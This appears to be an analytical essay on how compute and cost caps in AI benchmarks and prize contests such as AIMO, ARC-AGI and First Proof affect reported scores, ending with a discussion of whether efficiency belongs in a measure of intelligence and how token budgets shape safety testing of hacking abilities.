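| Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think, IMO 2025 | 35 | IMO | Proofs only | Sharing; approved competition |
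| DeepSeekMath-V2, 2025 problems | Gold level | Not an official entry | Parameters | Approved competition; training data |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron system, IMO 2026 | 30 | IMO | Parameters, later training data, code | Approval in doubt |
| RedNote's dots-note-3.0, IMO 2026 | 42 | Not reported | Release promised in July | Sharing; approval in doubt |
| Huawei's model, IMO 2026 | 42 | Not reported | Not reported | Sharing and approval in doubt |
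| Kimi K3 with added software, 2026 problems | 42 | Not an official entry | Parameters and software | Approved competition; training data |

OpenAI and Google DeepMind do not meet the sharing requirement, and $5 million probably would not have changed that, since it is little money to either company. They very likely do not meet the competition requirement either. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that only Google's score was officially certified, but *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* points out that the 2025 IMO had no formal agreements or rules for AI systems. The coordinator, one of the people who mark the scripts, was also concerned about transparency, because the IMO publishes students' marks even when they are zero, whereas a company could keep quiet if its model did badly.

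Chinese companies reported the first perfect scores a year later. *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) credits the social media company RedNote, while the Ukrainian news article *Математичний тріумф машин* (24 Канал, 2026) credits both RedNote and Huawei. RedNote said it would make its model open source "in the near future" but gave no date. If AIMO had approved the 2026 IMO, this promise could have been enough, because AIMO checks for sharing only when it makes the award.

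DeepSeekMath-V2 and Kimi K3 have public parameters, but their scores call for some caution because they come from unofficial tests on problems from an IMO that was already over. NVIDIA's own AI graders, for example, gave its system about 32 points for the proofs it submitted to the 2026 IMO, while the official graders gave it 30, with only one point each for problems 3 and 6. The gold-medal cutoff was 29, so the AI graders' error of about two points was larger than the one-point margin by which the system reached gold.

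NVIDIA comes closest to meeting all of AIMO's conditions. It took part officially, IMO graders marked its proofs, and it released two specially trained models under OpenMDW-1.1, a permissive licence for AI models. It also published the data for this additional training, the code and the submitted proofs. That covers everything on AIMO's 2024 list, unless AIMO now also expects the data used to train the model NVIDIA started from.

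The remaining question is whether the 2026 IMO was an approved competition. An official IMO entry does not settle this, because the AIMO Prize describes itself as independent of the IMO. The fully open contest of June 2026 was closer in form to the Grand Prize, with six problems and expert graders. However, AIMO's announcement did not present it as a chance to win the $5 million, and NVIDIA's model was not eligible for it.

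If AIMO held the deciding competition on the machine it used for AIMO 3, NVIDIA could not enter the same system, even though all the parts NVIDIA built are public. Each of the system's three models has 550 billion parameters, which take up 275 GB at 4 bits per parameter, more than three times the memory of that machine's single H100.

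## How much the limits change the results

The most direct way to measure how a hardware limit affects results is to rerun the same entries without it. AIMO Prize and OpenAI did this on 50 hidden problems, in a comparison that began in March 2025 and was published that September. They ran two of the leading AIMO 2 entries, from NVIDIA's team (NemoSkills) and a team called imagination-research, on eight H100 GPUs with no time limit. OpenAI's closed o3-preview attempted the same problems at three settings.

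At peak speed, eight H100s are about 16 times as fast as the contest machine's four L4s, and they have 640 GB of memory instead of 96 GB. Yet with the H100s, NemoSkills rose only from 33 problems to 35, and imagination-research from 34 to 35. o3-preview scored 43, 46 and 47. NemoSkills went from ten problems behind the lowest of those scores to eight behind.

Even these small gains may be luck, since Nitarach's identical AIMO 3 runs differed by as much as eight problems.

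The extra hardware was expensive. If an L4 rents for $0.70 to $1 an hour, a full five-hour run on the contest machine costs $14 to $20, or about 30 to 40 cents per problem. Eight H100s at $2 to $3 an hour each would cost $1.60 to $2.40 per problem for a run of the same length, and more for a longer one.

### Why the rerun understates the effect

Kaggle's limits may explain more of OpenAI's advantage than the rerun shows, because the teams had chosen and trained their models to fit the small machine, and the rerun did not change the size of those models. NVIDIA's model has 14 billion parameters, which at 8 bits each fill about 2% of the memory of eight H100s. The larger machine could make more attempts at each problem, or longer ones, but still with a small model.

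More attempts would probably have improved the results only slightly. NVIDIA's entry could already complete about 16 attempts per problem on Kaggle's machine, which is usually enough for a majority vote to find the model's most common answer. If that answer is wrong, several hundred more attempts will usually leave the result of the vote unchanged.

A team that had expected eight H100s would have built a different system. NVIDIA trained its model on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At 4 bits, these take up about 336 GB, so DeepSeek-R1 itself would have fitted on the eight H100s. NVIDIA had also trained a second model to pick the best of several solutions, but left it out because it was too slow for the contest. With eight H100s, NVIDIA could have used it. A rerun of the original entries cannot show how such a system would have scored.

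AIMO 3 gives a rough idea of how much a better model helps. Replacing gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b raised the score by about eight problems out of 50, which matches the gap between the rerun entries and o3-preview's lowest score. The two comparisons used different problems, so the match is partly a coincidence. Still, a limit seems to lower scores much more when it keeps out a better model than when it only reduces the number of attempts.

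### ARC-AGI-2 in late 2025

ARC has no such rerun, so the only possible comparison is between different systems under different limits. Chollet and colleagues explain that ARC reports leading scores only on its two hidden sets. The table shows the winning 2025 contest entry alongside the best commercial results that ARC Prize (2025) had verified when it announced the winners.

| System | Task set | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
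|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's contest entry | Private | 24% | $0.20 (hardware) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Semi-private | 31% | $0.81 (retail) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Semi-private | 37.6% | $2.20 (retail) |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | Semi-private | 54% | About $31 (retail) |

The best system outside the contest, Poetiq's software running on Gemini 3 Pro, scored 30 points higher than the best one inside it, NVIDIA's entry, and cost about 150 times as much per task. Poetiq's software accounted for 23 of those points and made Gemini 3 Pro 38 times as expensive to run. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro was only 7 points ahead of NVIDIA's entry. With 120 tasks in each set, the standard error of that difference is nearly 6 points, so that gap could easily be chance.

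NVIDIA's entry might not have gained 23 points from the same extra spending, because Poetiq's method relies on a model that can usefully criticise and rewrite its own answers. A small model trained on artificial puzzles may not be able to do that.

The different task sets are probably a minor problem here. A bigger concern is that the commercial models may have learned a good deal about ARC in training. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched numbers to colours in the puzzles, although its instructions had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The organisers concluded that the model had seen plenty of ARC data, but they could not tell how much this had raised its score. Contest entrants also deliberately trained on large numbers of ARC puzzles, so it isn't clear which side gained more.

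Scores also varied widely among teams under the same limits. The top five teams in 2025 all had the same hardware and a 12-hour limit, but their scores ranged from 6.5% to 24%.

### From 24% to 91% within the limits

A year later, the contest entries had overtaken all of these systems. Faisal reported that four teams passed 85% on the private tasks in the results of December 4, 2026. Yi-Chia Chen's entry, Fields Model, had the highest score, 91.25%.

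If the machine time for a run was still worth about $50, as in 2025, Chen's entry cost about $0.20 per task. The winning entry did much better than Claude Opus 4.8 had six months earlier, with 72.1%, and probably for less than a tenth of the price.

The score rose by 67 points in a year, while the contest stayed offline and limited to Kaggle's hardware. That is more than twice the 30-point gap between the best systems inside and outside the contest in late 2025. Better methods and models therefore made a much larger difference over that year than lifting the limits appeared to make in late 2025.

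Faisal attributes the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation. These methods can need little hardware, as some of the smaller entries show. One 76-million-parameter model, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on Kaggle's public leaderboard. It would have beaten the previous year's winner if the semi-private tasks behind that leaderboard are about as hard as the private ones.

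*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes another entry, AlexNot, which uses no neural network. The program searches for short rules that reproduce a puzzle's examples. It starts from a few built-in ideas about shapes and patterns, varies the most promising rules and keeps the better ones. It processes all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes on the contest machine, which left nearly the whole time limit for running NVIDIA's 2025 entry. Together, the two scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard.

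In late 2025, ARC Prize wrote that higher accuracy on these puzzles mainly required engineering, while efficiency still needed new science and ideas. Either those ideas arrived within a year, or they were less necessary than the organisers thought. They also warned that the public and hidden tasks were similar enough for a model to overfit, meaning that it learns patterns specific to one kind of puzzle without getting better at new kinds. Chen's 91.25% is good evidence that a small offline system can solve ARC-AGI-2, but weaker evidence that such a system could learn an unfamiliar kind of puzzle.

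### How long the limits delayed a score of 85%

OpenAI announced o3-preview's score of 87.5% on December 20, 2024, and ARC announced the first contest scores above 85% on December 4, 2026, about 23 and a half months later. These scores come from different tests, so the gap is an imperfect measure of the delay. o3-preview took ARC-AGI-1, an easier version that the contest dropped after 2024, so nobody had the chance to reach 85% on it under the 2025 or 2026 limits.

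The delay was much shorter on ARC-AGI-2. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported in an update dated December 25, 2025 that Poetiq's software, running GPT-5.2 for under $8 per task, had set a new record of 75%. This was on the public tasks, where scores tend to be higher. If no system had reached 85% by then, the first system outside the contest to reach it did so at most a little over eleven months before the contest entries. The actual delay was probably shorter, since the winning entries ran some time before ARC announced their scores.

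The compute limits do not account for all of that time, because contest entrants also had to wait for models they could download. A First Proof press release (2026) cites a May 2026 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were about four months behind closed ones on general benchmarks. If the same was true of ARC puzzles, a good part of the delay came from the ban on closed models.

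### ARC-AGI-3 and the choice of harness

In ARC-AGI-3, how much the limits appear to lower scores depends on the harness. Faisal reports these scores from December 2026, with ARC's standard harness and with the Provider Adapter, which preserves more of the model's reasoning.

| System | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Own software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – | – |
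| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | – |
| Tufa Labs (contest winner) | – | – | 72.56% |

No one claimed the contest's $700,000 Grand Prize. With the standard harness as the basis for comparison, the winning entry scored slightly higher than GPT-6.2 Astra and about 9 points lower than Fable 5.2, which would suggest that the limits had little effect on results. With the Provider Adapter, however, it was about 27 points behind Astra.

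The Provider Adapter seems the fairer comparison. Contest entrants write their own software and can save whatever they like between moves, so a harness that discards the reasoning of a company's model imposes a restriction that entrants do not face. But entrants can design their software specifically for ARC's games, while the adapter is meant for general use. The 27 points therefore reflect differences in models and software as well as the limits on compute.

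Tufa Labs' winning score was almost 10 points above the best score ARC Prize had reported in September for GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness. But no contest entry came close to the score Astra got with the Provider Adapter.

OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% by changing only the software around the model. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an even higher score for the same model, 95.35%, using their own harness, Schema, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*.

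Schema makes the model write a program that simulates the game. It compares the program's predictions with what has happened so far, corrects the program when they don't match, and plans its moves inside the simulation, where ARC does not count them.

The 95.35% score is somewhat inflated. Zeng and colleagues ran every game once, used a higher reasoning setting to rerun those that scored below 80, and kept the better result. The games were also public, and ARC has not verified the score. Even so, an 82-point gain is far too large to come mainly from rerunning low-scoring games. Someone who saw only the 13.3% score could easily have blamed the model for a weakness in the software around it.

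### First Proof's third batch

ARC and AIMO restrict both compute and closed models, so the effects of the two limits are hard to separate. First Proof, which tests AI on unpublished math research problems, comes closer to separating them. For its third batch, in October 2026, it gave five systems 24 hours to solve ten problems with known proofs of at most 12 pages. The harnesses had to be open source but could call closed models, and one system used an open-weight model.

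About 30 mathematicians graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, so a wrong answer could score lower than no answer. A proof counted as correct if its average score was at least 0.5. The table lists models from First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) and costs from its press release.

| System | Models | Correct | Cost of all ten problems |
|---|---|---|---|
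| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and Astra Pro, two Claude models, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 | $1,888 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 | $36 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | – |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | – |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 0 | About $2,000 |

A $100 cost cap would have lowered the best score in First Proof from 9 to 7, and a rule admitting only open-weight models would have lowered it to 0. Humanize spent slightly more than ProofCouncil, so a lack of money does not explain its result.

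Humanize differs from the others in more than openness. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean could search the web, which implies that Humanize and Siege could not. Humanize also had its own harness, and a harness can make a model perform worse. MerLean, which used GPT-6 Astra, solved three fewer problems than GPT-6 Astra alone. To isolate the effect of the model, First Proof would have to run Kimi K3 and a closed model in the same harness with the same tools.

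The comparison between ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra has a similar flaw. ProofCouncil solved two more problems at 52 times the cost, but it also used four models that the plain Astra run did not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra compute. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) makes the same objection, noting that the two systems differed in their models, organisation and tools. The extra solutions could have come from more attempts, better checking or a second company's model detecting an error.

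Chance also matters with only ten problems, since a system that could solve a quarter of such problems would still fail all ten about 6% of the time. Humanize is less likely to have come close, because the reviewers found major errors in all its proofs. They judged the system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, which would put it at least ten months behind.

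Kimi K3 did far better on school mathematics than on research problems, getting full marks on the 2026 IMO problems with the help of added software. A rule that admits only open models may therefore barely change the results of an olympiad but eliminate nearly all the successes on research problems. First Proof plans to test open-weight and closed systems separately in January 2027 to find out how the open ones fail.

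### The falling cost of a fixed score

A cap set in dollars becomes easier to meet as the cost of a given score falls. In December 2025, ARC Prize compared high-compute o3-preview with GPT-5.2 Pro and calculated that the cost of a similar score on ARC-AGI-1 had fallen by a factor of about 390 in one year. The table adds Claude Opus 4.8, which ARC Prize tested about six months later. All scores are on the semi-private tasks.

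| System | When tested | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-compute o3-preview | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 (estimate) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 (retail) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, medium setting | By June 2026 | 91.5% | $0.91 (retail) |

The factor of 390 depends on ARC's assumed price for o3-preview. It would be about 290 at ARC's first estimate and about 2,900 at the estimate ARC used for most of 2025. The fall in cost from GPT-5.2 Pro to Opus 4.8, a factor of about 13 in roughly six months, is more reliable because customers could buy both models.

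High-compute o3-preview is also an unusually wasteful starting point for measuring the fall in cost. Opus 4.8 at its low setting scored 12 points more than low-compute o3-preview for about a fortieth of the cost, by ARC's latest estimate. This roughly 40-fold fall is much smaller than the 5,000-fold fall between the top and bottom rows of the table, but about five times what Ord's forecast would have given over 18 months.

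On ARC-AGI-2, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task in late 2025, and Opus 4.8 scored 71.7% at $2.39 by June 2026, so the score nearly doubled at roughly the same price. This is one of the cleaner comparisons because both are commercial models from the same company, tested on the same hidden tasks at retail prices.

Lower scores have become very cheap. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network that Vakde trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The 67 cents covered all 400 public tasks, so each cost less than a fifth of a cent. In 2024, Greenblatt's system needed 2,048 programs per task for a similar score. According to The Decoder, Poetiq reported that its software scored over 40% on ARC-AGI-1 with the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for less than a cent per task.

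Some of the more dramatic ratios compare different things. Case and Danger say that AlexNot's 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks cost over 5,000 times less than similar contest scores in 2025. The $0.000035 per task they give for AlexNot is the price of the processor time it used, whereas the $0.20 for the contest entries is ARC's valuation of a full run. The contest scores were also on private tasks. AlexNot is certainly cheap, but the factor of 5,000 is too uncertain to measure progress.

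Costs on First Proof fell between the second and third batches, from $3,200 to $1,888 for ProofCouncil and from $117 to $36 for OpenAI's model, and each solved two more problems in the third batch. But First Proof had changed the problems and the scoring, so these figures do not measure the cost of a fixed level of ability. *From Solvers to Research* advises against combining the two batches into one success rate.

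As costs fall, a score that was too expensive to be eligible can become eligible within a year. In December 2024, high-compute o3-preview cost far more to run than ARC's $10,000 leaderboard limit. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro could score slightly higher on the same 100 tasks for $1,164.

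## Whether efficiency belongs in a measure of capability

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, and ARC Prize's case for limiting compute starts from that definition. But the efficiency in his formula is about information, and he left out the cost of computing, so a cost limit needs further arguments to support it.

### What Chollet's definition measures

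Chollet argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence in a machine. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must be good at learning. A chess program's skill may instead come from its programmers or from millions of practice games. He wrote that unlimited built-in knowledge or training data lets developers "buy" any level of skill at a task, even if the system cannot cope with anything new.

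His measure therefore compares skill with what the system needed to acquire it. For each task, the core of the formula is

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge the system has before it starts learning. Experience is the new, relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how far the behaviour needed in the test differs from the simplest behaviour that would have worked in training. The full formula also weights each task by its importance and averages over a chosen range of tasks.

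Suppose two systems reach the same skill on an equally difficult task, and both start with 0.2 of the information in the solution. If the first needs experience worth another 0.2 and the second needs 0.6, the totals are 0.4 and 0.8. The first system gets twice the score because its total is half as large.

Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. That length doesn't reflect whether the program takes a second or a billion years to run, so the formula doesn't reward computing quickly or cheaply.

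François Chollet's definition of intelligence focuses on information efficiency, which he thought was the most useful kind of efficiency for AI research at the time. He listed computing, time, energy and risk as other kinds that researchers could add to the definition, and expected them to become relevant in specialised applications. He did not claim to have found the one true definition of intelligence.

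### From learning efficiency to a cost cap

After testing o3-preview in December 2024, ARC Prize began requiring efficiency to be reported with each score, using cost as a first approximation. On its leaderboard page, it describes true intelligence as solving problems efficiently "with minimal resources".

Deriving a cost cap from the 2019 definition requires assuming that intelligence should economise on computing, that dollars measure computing well enough, and that a result above some price should not count at all. The last assumption is a big step, because Chollet's formula only lowers a wasteful learner's score, whereas a cap gives it no credit.

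Training data contains information about the tasks, whereas computing only works out the consequences of information the system already has. This weakens one possible argument for counting compute, that unlimited computing might produce skill just as unlimited data can. A system that finds the rule of a new puzzle after an enormous search has still found it from three examples. If it started with the same knowledge as a person who also needed three examples, the 2019 formula rates them equally.

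The analogy is better when a system can check its guesses against the real answer, because each check gives it new information. ARC mostly prevents this by allowing only two guesses per test grid, without revealing whether the first was correct before the second is made.

### Can search buy a score?

ARC Prize gives the example of ARC-AGI-1, where it wrote that basic brute-force enumeration could reach up to 50% years ago, when language models scored far lower. The figure probably refers to the 49% of private tasks that the 2020 entries solved combined, since the best single entry solved only 20%.

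A system could get a respectable score on ARC-AGI-1 without being good at learning. A cap on compute does little to fix this weakness in the test. The 2020 entries ran on Kaggle, within the contest's limits, and the search program AlexNot has more recently shown how little compute such methods can need. When search does well with little compute, harder or more varied tasks are a more direct remedy.

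Chollet accepted search in principle. In 2019 he suggested that a program to solve ARC might generate many candidate rules from a language of basic human concepts, then choose among those that fit the examples. He wanted the program to reuse pieces that had worked on other puzzles, which would make the search much more directed.

Enormous numbers of attempts can raise scores on some tests. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of AlphaCode, a system for programming contests. Its success rate rose from almost zero with one attempt per problem to over 15% with 1,000 and over 30% with a million. Each thousandfold increase added roughly 15 percentage points. If that continued, which is an optimistic assumption, AlphaCode would need about 10²⁰ attempts per problem to reach 100%.

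On other tests, extra computing often fails to improve accuracy. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks for AI agents, which are systems that work through a task in steps using tools such as a web browser. They made 36 comparisons between a lower and a higher reasoning setting of the same model, and in 21 of them the higher setting gave the same or lower accuracy. Spending more on computing raises scores mainly where a system can recognise a right answer when it finds one.

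### Comparing scores at different budgets

A better argument for measuring cost is that researchers who ignore it can misunderstand why a system scored well. In a 2024 paper, Kapoor and colleagues retested three published agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. The agents used elaborate methods such as planning, debugging and reflecting on mistakes. The researchers compared them with much simpler methods, all of which used the example tests supplied with each problem.

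One simple method called the same model up to five times, raising the randomness slightly each time, until its program passed the example tests. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from the best agent's. LATS, one of the published agents, cost over 50 times as much as this method. Another simple method started with a cheap model and moved to more expensive ones only after a failure. It was more accurate than the agent LDB and cost less than half as much.

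Papers on elaborate agents had not adequately tested alternatives such as repeated attempts, so readers could easily credit planning or reflection with gains that came from trying again. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that evaluations must control for cost even if researchers care only about new ideas. This argument is hard to answer because it does not depend on any view of what intelligence is.

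Measuring efficiency does not require a cap on compute or cost. Researchers can compare systems at equal budgets or publish a curve of score against cost. With a cap, they can compare systems at only one budget, and the ranking may differ at another.

The right budget also depends on the test. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested this for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens per run added about 12 percentage points on average, though they used only 12 problems, so the gain amounts to between one and two problems. On HealthBench, which tests medical advice, raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added 0.3 points. A low cap would hardly affect the HealthBench result but could seriously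 understate models' mathematical ability.

Measuring efficiency in dollars can also give different results from measuring it in tokens. In the 2025 study, Kapoor and colleagues identified the models that offered the best accuracy for a given budget on each of eight benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.1 was among them on three benchmarks when they counted tokens, but on only one when they counted dollars.

"AI Agents That Matter" (2024) recommends different measures for different readers. Researchers comparing methods should avoid dollars, because prices change and large companies can run the same calculations more cheaply. People choosing a product need dollars, because that is what they will pay. Publishing token counts helps both groups, since anyone can multiply them by current prices. ARC published token counts for o3-preview, so others can recalculate its cost.

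### When an answer costs more than a person

A result may be of little practical use if a person could produce it for less. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a person. It gives its agents enough compute for their performance to level off. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* compares this with Formula 1 racing, which shows what is possible but not what is practical.

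Ord estimated from METR's data that o3 cost $350 for each hour of human work on tasks at its limit, which took a person about an hour and a half. An attempt by o3 would cost $525, and since half of the attempts failed, a success would cost $1,050 on average. A person charging $120 an hour would cost $180. This comparison assumes that somebody can tell which attempts succeeded without further expense.

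Ord warned that METR had estimated o3's price from that of an older model, and the 2025 study by Kapoor and colleagues notes that o3's price later fell by 80%. Taking 80% off the estimate gives $105 per attempt and $210 per success. The price change therefore took the model's cost per success from nearly six times the person's to only slightly more.

Ord also suspected that the hourly cost of leading agents was rising with each generation. He called the evidence moderate, and it came from a few models on one chart. Costs at the limit of a model's ability can be a poor guide to everyday use. o3 cost about $40 an hour on the tasks where it gave the best value.

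For the most valuable problems, there may be no human price to compare with the system's. If nobody has found a cure or a proof, a system that finds one for $1 million can't be called more expensive than a person. A cap based on human wages makes sense for routine work such as customer service, but it makes much less sense for research.

A system's cost on a benchmark can also differ greatly from its cost in real use. Kapoor and colleagues describe NovelQA, on which a model reads a whole novel once and then answers all the questions about it together. Looking up relevant passages instead would cost about half as much on this benchmark, but less than a twentieth as much when users ask one question at a time, because a model that reads the whole novel has to process it again for each question. A cap on benchmark cost could therefore exclude a system that is cheap in practice.

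### One success at any price

People who oppose counting cost often argue that if a system has done something, then it can be done. Someone who dismissed the high-compute o3-preview's score because of its price would have been surprised when a far cheaper model beat it a year later.

This argument needs a strict definition of success. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 answers per run and gave credit if any was right. In half of the runs, the model received no feedback on whether its answers were correct, so it could get credit without identifying the right one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

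For computer code with good tests, it is reasonable to count a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, because users can run the tests and keep the program that passes. Users would have no such tests for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions on many subjects. Repeated attempts raised scores on the exam by 25.2 points when the model received feedback and by 9.3 points without it. A claim that AI can answer these questions "at any price" should include the cost of finding the right answer among the wrong ones.

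A single success may also be luck. McFadyen and colleagues counted a model as able to solve a task only if it did so in at least two separate runs. A similar rule would make an expensive result more convincing without excluding it because of its cost.

### Prices that move while the system stays the same

A system can cross a dollar threshold without changing, as low-compute o3-preview did when ARC revised its price estimates. Supporters of a cap could count something more stable, such as tokens, but a token from a large model takes much more calculation than one from a small model. Counting the parameters a model uses for each token has problems too. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of Mistral, which compared models this way. By that measure, its Mixtral 8x7B would cost about the same as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but one provider charged twice as much for Mixtral.

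Counting operations would avoid most of these difficulties, but few companies publish the counts for their closed models. Using dollars is therefore understandable if the result also includes the date, the price and the number of tokens.

### What the human comparison leaves out

The few dollars that a person charges to solve an ARC puzzle cover a few minutes of an adult's time, but not the years of childhood and schooling before it or the evolution of the human brain. Critics can reasonably say that a comparison with AI should include this earlier development.

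An AI company's retail price may recover some of the cost of training, just as a wage may repay some of the cost of education, but neither covers every cost. Comparing the two is still fair for an employer choosing between a person and a program, because the employer has to pay only today's price.

The objection is more serious if the comparison is meant to show whether people or AI systems are more efficient in general. Chollet defended his own definition by arguing that evolution can encode only a limited amount of information in DNA. He designed ARC around basic concepts, such as objects and counting, that he believed people largely have from birth. If AI systems start with these concepts too, evolution gives people no unfair advantage in information.

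That answer does not work for compute, because evolution may have passed on little information, but finding it took hundreds of millions of years and a vast number of lives. A definition of intelligence based on total computing would have to include at least some of that process. Counting only the cost of running a finished mind can leave it out, but this no longer compares how efficiently each mind learned. People still do very well on running cost. ARC Prize notes that a person solves a puzzle on a few cents' worth of energy.

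### Testing for dangerous abilities

The case against low budgets is strongest in safety testing. Someone testing whether a model can help with hacking wants to know what an attacker could do with it, and attackers do not have to follow a contest's limits.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests in which the institute and the security company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and models solved about 8% of its tasks only when the budget rose above 10 million. The average run still cost around $10, and none cost more than $60. A test capped at 10 million tokens would have missed abilities that almost any attacker could afford.

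AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests why this happens. The number of tokens an agent needs rises with the time the task would take a skilled person, from thousands for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. A fixed token limit therefore stops agents on the longest tasks first. In one simulated attack on a company's network, which AISI estimated would take an expert about 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

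The token budget can greatly change a summary measure of capability. AISI estimates the length of hacking task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. The longest task in the set takes 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, but the increase is too large to dismiss.

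Progress also looked about 60% faster at the higher budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. For example, if task length doubled every eight months at the low budget, it would double every five months at the high one.

The effect of a larger token budget depends on the task and the model, so a tester has to check whether scores have levelled off. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, McFadyen and colleagues found that increasing the budget from about 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 points. AISI also cites METR results suggesting that some software tasks may not benefit from ever larger budgets.

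AISI still uses a cap for some purposes. According to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*, it limits models to 2.5 million tokens in its long-running series of hacking tests so that it can compare results over time. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot estimate how long a task they can handle. AISI reported that even with the limit, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks.

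Cost also matters to risk because it affects how many people could use a dangerous ability. Irregular suggests reporting the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. If each attempt uses its full budget, a success takes an average of 40 million tokens at the low budget and 167 million at the high one.

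An attacker who can retry might therefore prefer many short attempts. But the averages may hide tasks that the model never solves with 2 million tokens, however often it tries, and those need the larger budget. A safety tester needs results and costs for both budgets.

### Three cases

Suppose a program costs $30,000 to run on the ARC tasks, three times the leaderboard limit. If new chips then do the same calculations for a tenth of the price, the cost falls to $3,000. The program now passes under a dollar cap, though neither it nor its answers have changed. Its result under Chollet's 2019 formula, or under a cap on operations, would stay the same.

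Opponents of dollar caps are right that the program could already solve the tasks before it became cheaper to run. But the lower cost is still important because many more people can now afford to use the program, which matters to businesses and, if the ability is dangerous, to safety testers. A dollar cap is a good measure of who can use the program but a poor measure of what it can do.

Suppose two systems give identical answers to 100 puzzles and get 88 right. One costs $20 per puzzle. The other uses 172 times as much compute, the ratio between the two o3-preview settings, and costs $3,440 per puzzle. A cap of $100 per puzzle would count the first system's answers and reject the second's, which makes no sense if the question is whether AI can solve 88 of these puzzles.

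Two systems with the same score but different costs are not necessarily equally good. The more expensive one might be right in only 60% of its attempts on a typical puzzle and rely on a majority vote among 172 attempts, which would pick the right answer more than 99% of the time. On a job with ten such steps and no chance to vote at each one, it would succeed less than 1% of the time. The cheaper system might do much better on that job, and might also solve more puzzles if it had the larger budget. The score does not show these differences, so the cost is worth publishing even if it does not decide who passes.

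A program could try every possible rule, starting with the shortest, until it found one that fit a puzzle's examples. A student could write it in an afternoon. But if the right rule takes 200 bits to write down, there are about 10⁶⁰ possible rules of that length. Even at 10³⁰ rules a second, far more than all the world's computers could try, the search would take trillions of times the age of the universe.

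Hardly anyone would say that a program can solve the puzzle if it needs more resources than exist, so resources must matter to some extent. This supports counting efficiency only slightly, because people who accept one success at any price can also reject the program, which will never produce one. The example shows that the resources have to exist, but it gives no reason to set the limit at $10,000.

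The same case shows a gap in the 2019 formula, which ignores running time. The formula gives no credit for finding the simplest rule that fits the examples if that rule also works in the test, because the generalisation difficulty of such a task is zero for every system. Even a system that solves the task in a second gets no credit. Researchers who want to rank the fast system higher have to add computing efficiency to the definition, as Chollet said they could.

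### The word and the purpose

Some of this dispute is about the meaning of "intelligence". In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker had always thought of intelligence as a capacity, while Chollet describes it in terms of a process. The other speaker doubts that efficiency in acquiring skills covers everything people mean by the word, but agrees that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. That seems the most reasonable position, and it is compatible with Chollet's modest claims for his definition.

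An older complaint is that critics move the goalposts by saying, whenever a machine does something impressive, that it was not really thinking. Chollet replied that the complaint confuses the intelligence of the researchers who built a chess program with the program they produced. His reply works well for a machine that plays only chess, but less well for o3-preview, which solved puzzles that neither it nor its developers had seen.

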